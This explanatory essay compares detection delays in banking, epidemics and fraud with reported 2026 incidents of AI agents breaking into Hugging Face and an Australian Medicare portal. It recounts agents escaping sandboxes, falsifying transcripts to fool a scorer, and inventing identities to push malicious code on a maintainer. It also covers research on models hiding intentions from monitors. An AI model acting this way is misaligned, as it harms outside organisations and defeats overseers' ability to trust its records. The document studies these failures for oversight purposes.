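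Tangible common equity is the shareholders' stake excluding items such as goodwill. The figures for the end of 2022 come from MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Slides from ABFER, an Asian economic research organisation, show roughly how the losses arose. A portfolio's duration is approximately the percentage it loses when interest rates rise by one percentage point. In the slides' simplified balance sheet, the bank had $200 billion of assets with an average duration of 3.8 years, so a three-point rise cost it about $22.8 billion. A gain on its debts reduced the net loss to $21 billion, which still exceeded its $15 billion of equity.

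Much of Silicon Valley Bank's loss did not reduce its reported capital. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* explains that a bank can record securities at their original cost if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. If it sells some of them, it generally has to revalue the rest at market prices. Selling these bonds to pay depositors could therefore have forced the bank to report a much larger loss.

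But the market value of those bonds was in the bank's quarterly filings, as Kupiec (2023) told the Senate. He called it "shocking" that supervisors had failed to appreciate the effect of rising rates. He also noted that the Federal Reserve's November 2022 financial stability report had not highlighted the problems that brought the bank down.

Supervisors had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses. In 2022 one of its directors told them that controls always lag behind growth. The bank had also failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. It responded partly by changing the assumptions behind its measurements, and it removed hedges against rising rates. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities and did too little about those they identified. Rosengren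 and Comati (2026) argue in *Failure of SVB Oversight* that American supervision in general encourages forceful action once risks have produced losses rather than when banks first take them.

More than 90 per cent of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000. Many of its customers shared venture capital investors, so news could spread quickly among them. On 9 March customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, more than a fifth of the bank's liabilities in ABFER's simplified balance sheet. Managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day, which would have brought the total to more than three-quarters of liabilities. By comparison, the average failing bank before deposit insurance lost 14 per cent of its deposits between its last report and its closure.

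The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on "a textbook case of mismanagement" and on its own supervisors. Its review also criticised the loosening of rules for midsize banks after 2018, while American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's rate rises. The review covers events only up to 8 March (Federal Reserve, *Preface*, 2023), so it explains how the bank became vulnerable but not how depositors decided to withdraw their money.

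### Why did banks with larger losses survive?

Higher interest rates lowered the value of assets at almost every American bank. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the market value of banks' assets was $2.2 trillion below the value in their accounts. The average bank's assets had lost 10 per cent of their value, and those of the worst-hit twentieth of banks had lost at least 20 per cent.

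A net loss of $21 billion on $200 billion of assets is 10.5 per cent, close to the average. The comparison is rough, because ABFER's balance sheet is simplified and its figure allows for the gain on the bank's debts. Still, a near-average loss does not fit well with the Federal Reserve's description of the bank as an outlier in interest-rate risk. The Federal Reserve also called the bank's reliance on uninsured deposits unusually high, which fits Jiang and colleagues' explanation better.

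In the published version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues show that a run can make a bank insolvent even if it can sell all its assets at once for their full market price. This is partly because low-interest deposits are valuable to a bank. Suppose a bank has bonds that cost $100 million and are now worth $90 million, and owes depositors $95 million. It pays them 1 per cent while market rates are 5 per cent, which saves it $3.8 million a year. If depositors accept this for three years, the saving is worth about $10.3 million today. The table compares two such banks that differ only in the share of their deposits that is uninsured.

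| $ million | 10% uninsured | 90% uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds at market value | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits | 95 | 95 |
| Value of cheap deposits if everyone stays | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Net worth if everyone stays | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Withdrawals if all uninsured depositors leave | 9.5 | 85.5 |
| Value of the cheap deposits that remain | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| Net worth after they leave | 4.3 | −4.0 |

At the first bank, an uninsured depositor has no reason to leave even if all the others do, because the bank would still be solvent. At the second, if the others leave, anyone who stays has a claim on an insolvent bank, so each uninsured depositor should leave if she expects the rest to. With these numbers, a run can make a bank insolvent if more than about 52 per cent of its deposits are uninsured. Larger bond losses would lower that figure.

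This explains how a bank could lose more than Silicon Valley Bank on its bonds and still keep its depositors, but it doesn't mean that every survivor was safe. Correia and colleagues' 2026 review cites a study that found runs on 22 banks in 2023, with weak banks more likely to have one. According to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself*, First Republic's depositors withdrew more than $100 billion in March. The bank failed soon afterwards, as did Signature Bank.

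Most of the 22 banks survived, but with help from the authorities. After Silicon Valley Bank closed, the authorities protected its uninsured depositors and offered other banks loans against the face value of their bonds, even though the bonds' market value was lower. Jiang and colleagues think that without intervention many more banks would have been at risk of self-fulfilling runs, in which depositors' fear that a bank will fail could cause it to fail.

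### Was the failure already fixed?

Unlike the bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model, Silicon Valley Bank was not sound. If it had sold all its assets at market prices at the end of 2022, it probably could not have repaid all its depositors, and restoring their confidence would not have removed the loss. Whether the bank was insolvent in the wider sense depends on how long depositors would have kept money there at low interest. They had been withdrawing since 2022, so the bank could not count on keeping those deposits until its bonds matured.

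Expectations still mattered, because the bonds were worth much the same on 7 March as on 9 March, and other banks with comparable losses stayed open. A study of Greek depositors after the country's debt crisis, cited in Correia and colleagues' review, also suggests that both causes matter. It attributed two-thirds of withdrawals to worsening fundamentals and the rest to the way one person's withdrawal encourages another's. That split is specific to Greece, and nobody has a comparable figure for Silicon Valley Bank.

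The bank's losses and uninsured deposits seem to have made a run likely by early 2023, without determining when it would happen or making failure certain. A gradual rescue was possible in principle if depositors stayed calm, though each month of withdrawals would have made it harder.

The bank's managers lost control well before the authorities did. They could have kept the hedges or raised capital before the losses grew so large. By March 2023 the bank needed investors' money, and when it asked for this publicly, every depositor learned at once that the bank was in trouble. The government could still have stopped the run on 9 March by guaranteeing all deposits. It protected the uninsured depositors after the bank closed, so they kept their money, but the shareholders lost everything.

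## Is the delay caused by slow processes, poor measurement or concealment?

Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses were in its public filings before the run, but in most of the earlier cases people lacked the figures they needed. Passive delay comes from the process itself, such as the years between catching HIV and falling ill. Measurement delay comes from poor instruments or slow reporting. Adversarial delay occurs when someone or something hides the problem. Most of the historical cases involve more than one type of delay.

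| Case | Passive | Measurement | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in early 2020 | More than three weeks from infection to death | Officials mostly tested travellers | |
| HIV before 1981 | About ten years from infection to AIDS | No test for the virus existed | |
| Global warming | Oceans take decades to warm | Few direct measurements of aerosols | |
| Ozone loss | | Slow data processing and a faulty reading at the South Pole | Secret production of CFC-11 after 2012 |
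| American thrifts | Losses reached the accounts over several years | Examiners could not classify risky loans | Officials relaxed accounting rules, which hid losses |
| Banks before 2008 | Defaults came long after the bad lending | Ratings relied on years without a national fall in house prices | Lehman's Repo 105 |
| Silicon Valley Bank | | Reported capital left out much of the bond loss | |

The table covers only delays in noticing a problem, so it leaves out regulators' forbearance towards thrifts they knew were insolvent.

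### Which delays can people correct for?

A passive delay usually follows a stable pattern. Suppose a health department knows from experience that its records include 40 per cent of cases three days after patients fall ill. If the records now show 200 people who fell ill three days ago, the true number is about 500. The correction works because a virus doesn't incubate longer when hospitals test more people.

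When the delay comes from measurement, better instruments or faster reporting shorten it. The ozone over Antarctica was the same whichever instrument scientists used, so one correct ground reading was enough to confirm the satellite's measurements.

A delay caused by concealment changes in response to the detector. Suppose a company's auditors check every payment above $10,000 and usually catch false invoices within a month. An employee who knows this can submit false invoices for $9,000 instead. The auditors' good record then applies only to thieves who don't know the rule, and lowering the limit to $5,000 will help only until the employee hears about it.

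Concealment also makes a clean inspection less informative. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a company has a serious problem, and that an inspection would find it nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. If the inspector finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 per cent

If the company hides problems so well that the inspector would find only one in ten, the same clean result lowers the chance only slightly, to 9.1 per cent.

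People who hide something can't always control all the evidence, as the air samples that exposed the illicit CFC-11 showed.

### How long do intruders and fraudsters stay hidden?

Records of computer intrusions and workplace fraud show how long people can hide when they try. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. The median time before anyone noticed was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 but far below the 146 days that Fixed Intel reports for 2015. Victims found the first evidence in 52 per cent of cases, outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in 14 per cent.

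The last group makes the median hard to interpret, because criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves, which helps keep the median short. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers. Intrusions using one hidden access tool lasted 393 days on average. Organisations commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they may have deleted the record of how it began.

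Detection also took longer when organisations learned of an intrusion from outsiders. ZeroHunt, quoting the news site Help Net Security, gives a median of 25 days in those cases, compared with about 9 days when organisations found the intrusion through their own monitoring.

Theft by employees usually stays hidden much longer. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studies such cases every two years, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 of them from 143 countries and territories. According to Accounting Today, a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds. CFO Brew reports that employees provided 55 per cent of the tips, and that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method.

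Durations varied widely around the median. A third of the frauds lasted less than six months and 5 per cent lasted more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that employers caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years.

One likely reason that employee fraud typically takes a year to detect, and an intrusion a fortnight, is that the employee has permission to use the company's systems, whereas an intruder's mere presence is abnormal. An AI system working inside its developer's network is more like the employee in this respect. Both figures exclude undetected cases, so the true typical times are probably longer.

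### When did the AI incidents of 2026 begin and come to light?

In 2026 several AI companies learned that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were working as agents, carrying out many steps on their own using software tools. The largest known incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data.

The table lists the date each incident started and the dates when someone noticed it, identified the AI system responsible, and told those affected or the public. Unknown dates are blank.

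| Incident | Onset | Detection | Attribution | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face, 19 July at OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | By 12 August | 10 September to the agency, 24 September to the public |
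| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | April for the earliest | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's model enters three companies' systems during a test | May | | | |
| Agents exceed their permissions in British government tests | | | | 4 August |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The source for the tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute is *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology. A Ukrainian news story, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, briefly mentions Google's incident and calls it the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, although Anthropic's earliest breach happened the month before.

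The Medicare case involved both late detection and late disclosure. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened, and emailed the government agency on 10 September, at least 29 days after that. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government released in November. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

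OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review old training and test runs. It then waited to disclose the breach because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

More time passed after OpenAI's emailed notice reached an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff read it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He complained about OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent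 hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI disclosed its agents' role a day after identifying it. The longer delay came earlier, when staff saw warning signs but did not recognise how serious they were.

### Did the models hide, or did nobody look?

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without access to the public internet. Agents had already tried to get around these limits during training on 8 May, 72 days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

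| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software store | Took it offline, fixed the weaknesses and resumed tests on 7 July |
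| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Investigated, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents found another way onto the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand in early July how significant the agents' communication was. On 17 July OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were probably the attackers, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

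OpenAI therefore had several of the relevant facts in time. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June and investigated fully, they would have been acting two weeks before the attack. The case resembles Nimbus-7 more than Lehman, because the instruments recorded something real and people misjudged what it meant.

The agents also tried to falsify evidence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

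Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. They had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. At least 20 per cent showed clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. This is adversarial behaviour in the sense used here, because the agents were adapting to a detector they believed in, even though it did not exist.

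But this tampering probably did little to delay discovery. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials. In the cases they saw, agents who wrote about altering transcripts wanted to fool the scorer, not people. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the most serious cases of such deception, an agent submitted a harmful software change with a misleading description.

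The motive offers limited reassurance, because a person who later reads a falsified transcript will see the same false entries as the scorer, whichever of them the agent had in mind. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and covered almost nothing before 7 July or after 13 July. They could not rule out subtler tampering. They relied for most of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

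A lack of monitoring explains the other dated delays better than concealment does. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure. The tests were supposed to be offline, but someone had left the internet connected by mistake, and the evidence stayed in the records until the company looked. IST notes that none of the incidents it analysed, including Anthropic's and the Hugging Face attack, had real-time monitoring. OpenAI's security team found the Medicare breach in its records of past runs. According to Albanese, the Australian system repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent got around the barriers, so the attempts were not especially well hidden.

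After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on some of the agents' transcripts and found that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions. This suggests that OpenAI could have avoided the delay with tools it already had, but because the transcripts came from a known attack, the test doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise in ordinary work.

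The British tests provide the clearest example of an agent trying to deceive a person. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 of them by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer, who was outside the test and had no access to the agent's reasoning, recognised the attempt and refused.

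These incidents cannot show how often concealment succeeds, because a model that hid its actions well enough would not have been detected and so would not be in the table.

### Can models recognise a test?

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good results may not show that it behaves reliably. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider rules against deception before acting, then measured how often it took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

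The models' written reasoning often showed awareness that they were being evaluated. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The true rate in ordinary use might therefore be higher than 0.4 per cent, although the experiment cannot show by how much.

Another OpenAI experiment came closer to showing delay caused by concealment. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to read another's reasoning and flag plans to cheat on coding tasks. When they trained the second model heavily to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat, which made the monitor less useful.

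Both experiments used models from 2025 in artificial settings, and recognising a test is different from hiding misconduct in real work. A model might follow rules more carefully when a task resembles a test, without any plan to conceal. Its test results would then be misleading, and the delay would come from poor measurement.

In one of Anthropic's breaches, Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and was less careful because it believed it was in a test. It reasoned that its planned action would be a genuine attack if it took place on the real internet, but then concluded that its surroundings were staged, as stated in its instructions, and went ahead. Software it published ran on 15 systems belonging to people with no connection to the test.

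The conditions of the 2026 incidents also differed from ordinary use. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions in the same kind of test could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That comparison covered only attacks, so it doesn't show how often models hide their actions from the people who use them.

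## Does loss of control over AI have a growth rate that can be measured?

Some of the AI incidents of 2026 took months to come to light, which matters more if the problem is growing quickly. Epidemiologists can measure a virus's growth because infections are countable and cause more infections at a typical interval. If a generation lasts G days and the reproduction number is R, the doubling time is

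G × ln 2 / ln R

If each generation of infections takes 5 days, cases double every 5 days when R is 2, every 19 days when R is 1.2, and never when R is 1 or less.

Several things in AI might grow in a similar way: the length of tasks that models can complete, the number of reported incidents, how much AI helps with AI research, and the number of copies a model makes of itself.

### Longer and longer tasks

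METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of growth in AI capability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

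The doubling time depends on where the calculation starts. METR's January figures give about 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Of two later estimates, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the stricter 80 per cent horizon, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months.

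Statistical choices also affect the estimated doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. METR then made a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, March 2026). If the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20 per cent and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time would be 4.3 months.

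METR is also running out of hard tasks. It evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). When a model completes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to locate its limit. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 128 in a year, but METR might not be able to distinguish this from a sharp slowdown using the same tasks.

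Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure loss of control. METR measures how well models complete tasks that people assign. Whether a model also breaks rules depends on its inclinations, its permissions and how closely people watch it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) suggests that models that plan better may also become better at scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers did not intend. But improved training may make them less inclined to scheme. The paper treats both possibilities as unproven.

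Growth in time horizons is also harder to interpret than growth in an epidemic. Infections produce further infections, but people build a model with a 32-hour horizon by using more chips, data and research than went into the one with a 16-hour horizon. Time horizons therefore have no natural generation and no equivalent of the reproduction number of one, above which an epidemic grows.

### Counting incidents on social media

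Reported incidents come closer to loss of control itself. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that might show an AI system misbehaving. The Centre is a British research organisation that runs the Loss of Control Observatory with government funding.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
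| Posts that mention AI, contain words suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for the strength of the evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus slightly more closely than the experts had agreed with each other. The total still depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so requiring a 6 would have left only 182. A score of 5 means that scheming or something related to it is more plausible than an innocent error, but the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor.

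The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter grew 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that growing discussion of the subject cannot explain the whole increase.

The middles of those two months are about 120 days apart, so incidents doubled roughly every 52 days. Relative to the number of posts that passed the first filter, they doubled about every 77 days. If growth had continued at these rates, the observatory would have found between about 1,100 and 2,100 incidents in July. It found just over 300, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

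*AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (The News International, 2026) reports that July was a record month, but the 32 days to 12 March had about as many incidents. June had only about half as many, so the count must have fallen between March and June. Unless the observatory changed its method, these numbers do not fit steady exponential growth.

### What else could raise the count?

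Missing a constant share of incidents would not distort their measured growth rate, as with COVID-19 cases. But the amount of AI use and the share of incidents that people report can both change quickly.

Suppose that one in every 10,000 tasks goes wrong and that users post about 1 per cent of those failures. If the number of tasks triples and the share posted rises to about 1.6 per cent, the number of posted failures rises almost fivefold, even though the models fail at the same rate. Both changes are plausible for that winter. Companies released several models designed to act as agents, and OpenClaw, a freely available system for running personal agents, appeared in November 2025.

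Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more use, heavier use or different reporting could explain the rise. To calculate a failure rate, they would need the total number of interactions in which a model could have misbehaved, which their method cannot provide. AI companies could supply much better data from their own records.

Users may also have become more alert to misbehaviour and more likely to post about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents in the second half of July. Daily counts could show whether the rise began before the disclosures.

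Other biases make the count too low. The observatory can find an incident only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and describes it on X. Eastern Eye reports that most of the incidents recorded in 2026 came from software developers. Many developers cannot post transcripts because their work is confidential.

The incidents also differ greatly in severity, but each counts as one. An OpenClaw agent removed a gym member from the waiting list for a class to give its own user the place, while Claude Code deleted a company's live systems, including two and a half years of students' work. Most incidents did limited or reversible harm, and the researchers found no catastrophic cases. Stix and colleagues would probably class most of them as deviation, their mildest degree of loss of control. The strict form, which is permanent, has not happened, so it has no growth rate to measure.

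Some of the serious failures may have been simple mistakes. For example, Google's Antigravity coding tool deleted everything on a user's drive after he asked it to clear a cache. This makes a rising count harder to interpret, because mistakes and scheming call for different remedies.

A count of minor AI incidents could still be useful. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues compare it to reports of near misses in aviation, which can reveal a problem before a crash. But one incident, such as a deleted database, does not normally cause another, so the count has no reproduction number even if it grows.

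### A reproduction number for AI research

If AI helps people build better AI, which then helps even more, improvements might multiply the way infections do. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a "recursive reproduction number" for this process.

Suppose that AI capability is advancing at speed v when a lucky discovery puts it slightly ahead of its previous course. The better AI makes researchers more productive, which extends the lead. But the remaining discoveries are harder, which slows progress and shrinks the lead. If ξ is the size of the lead, it changes at the rate

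dξ/dt = v × χa × ξ(t − τ) − v × σ × ξ(t)

Here a is the proportional gain in research productivity that one more unit of capability could bring. Some of that gain is lost when ideas fail in testing or wait for computing power, and the remaining share, χ, reaches the next AI system after a delay τ. Productivity also falls by a proportion σ per unit of capability because progress becomes harder.

Without feedback, the lead would fade at rate vσ and last for an average of 1/(vσ). During that time it generates new gains at rate vχa. Multiplying the two gives the total gain that one unit of lead produces:

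R = χa/σ

In the simplest epidemic models, R is likewise the rate at which a person infects others multiplied by how long that person stays infectious.

For example, suppose one more unit of capability could make researchers 20 per cent more productive, half of that gain reaches the next system, and progress becomes 8 per cent harder. R is then 0.5 × 20/8, or 1.25, so each gain leads to a larger one. If 30 per cent of the gain reaches the next system, R is 0.75 and the gains shrink towards zero.

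The speed v cancels out, so in this model more money or more chips can make AI advance faster without changing whether improvements multiply. A steep rise in METR's time horizon would therefore not show that R is above one. R could also be above one without anyone noticing it in a chart of AI progress. With the starting values of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, which include a delay of half a year, an R of 1.25 would make the lead double only about every 35 years if nothing else changed. Faster research would shorten the doubling time, but not below about 19 months unless the delay also fell. That limit comes from the epidemic formula at the start of this section, with the delay as the generation.

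AI development could therefore become self-amplifying well before the acceleration is visible. This could later reverse, because progress may become so difficult that R falls below one again. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R falls below one well before AI reaches the level he labels general intelligence. An R above one would mean that capabilities might start to grow faster than the past trend suggests, but it would not mean that people had lost control, since they could still be directing the research.

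Measuring R at a single company might not be enough, because companies learn from one another. Suppose each gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain of 0.7 at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

Nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly, and the results depend greatly on them. When Burtsev raises a from 0.5 to 15 with his other assumptions unchanged, the time between general intelligence and superintelligence, as he defines them, falls from 53 years to about five months. He presents these figures as illustrations rather than forecasts. A real estimate would require evidence of how much better AI raises later research productivity, what share of the gains reaches the next system, how long a development cycle takes, how quickly progress gets harder, and how much passes between organisations.

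### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the strength of this feedback from existing data. For AI progress to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, the product of three numbers must exceed one. The paper calls this "self-sustaining acceleration".

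| Relationship | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, relative to growth in research effort | About 1, since both roughly tripled each year |
| Gain in capability for each unit of growth in efficiency | 6.5 |
| Gain in research effort for each unit of capability | Unknown |

Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given standard. Cunningham's team measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold, which is one unit on the team's natural logarithmic scale.

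The unknown number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

To see whether AI meets that standard, the researchers compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview that AI had made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

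ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9 per cent a point. Multiplied by 6.5, this is about 0.56, well below one. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors also think that the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the feedback weaker still.

The conclusion is less certain than the gap suggests, because 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect is probably growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

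The threshold is uncertain too. One cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent and even the average would exceed it. But effort may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return on research, which would raise the threshold again.

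Even if AI passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the resources, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that stage, overall efficiency can at most double. AI might also get better at writing code and optimising algorithms without improving nearly as much at other work. Shortages of chips, power or data could also slow progress.

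Cunningham's team lists data that companies could publish to settle some of this. The most important are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside each company, how research spending is divided among people, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Anthropic published estimates related to the last of these in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in February and 26 per cent in August. The share therefore doubled more than four times in six months, but two more doublings would take it past 100 per cent. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these estimates.

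This index measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the next model arrives. If Claude led every project but each experiment still had to wait for the same chips, the index would reach 100 per cent while research sped up only a little. To turn the index into a reproduction number, Anthropic would need to show how a rise in it changes the pace of later research.

### Models that copy themselves

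Loss of control over AI would most resemble an epidemic if a model copied itself onto other computers and each copy did the same. In the controlled tests of *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that models posed no credible threat of self-replication. In later controlled tests, models copied themselves between deliberately vulnerable machines when researchers told them to, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

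Outside experts doubted that this would work as well under real conditions. The most capable models are very large and need powerful hardware. Anyone monitoring a company's network would probably notice hundreds of gigabytes moving across it. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that it was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to replicate itself. He was more worried about criminals using AI agents for familiar kinds of attack.

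A reproduction number would be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. It depends on how many suitable computers a copy can reach and how quickly defenders respond, so the success rate in such a test is not a reproduction number. The observatory's records include agents that started other agents without permission. In one case, a Gemini agent that was only allowed to plan reportedly started a second agent that could change code. That is one generation, and an outbreak would require the second agent to start more agents.

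### How much growth can a delay hide?

Of these candidates, only capability has a doubling time that several organisations have estimated, so it is the only one for which a calculation like those for COVID-19 is possible. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May 2026, about two months after evaluating it. If capability doubles every four months, a two-month wait hides growth of

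2^(2/4) ≈ 1.4 times

The table shows how the result changes with the length of the delay and the estimate of the doubling time.

| Delay | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |
| 2 years | 290 times | 64 times | 13 times |

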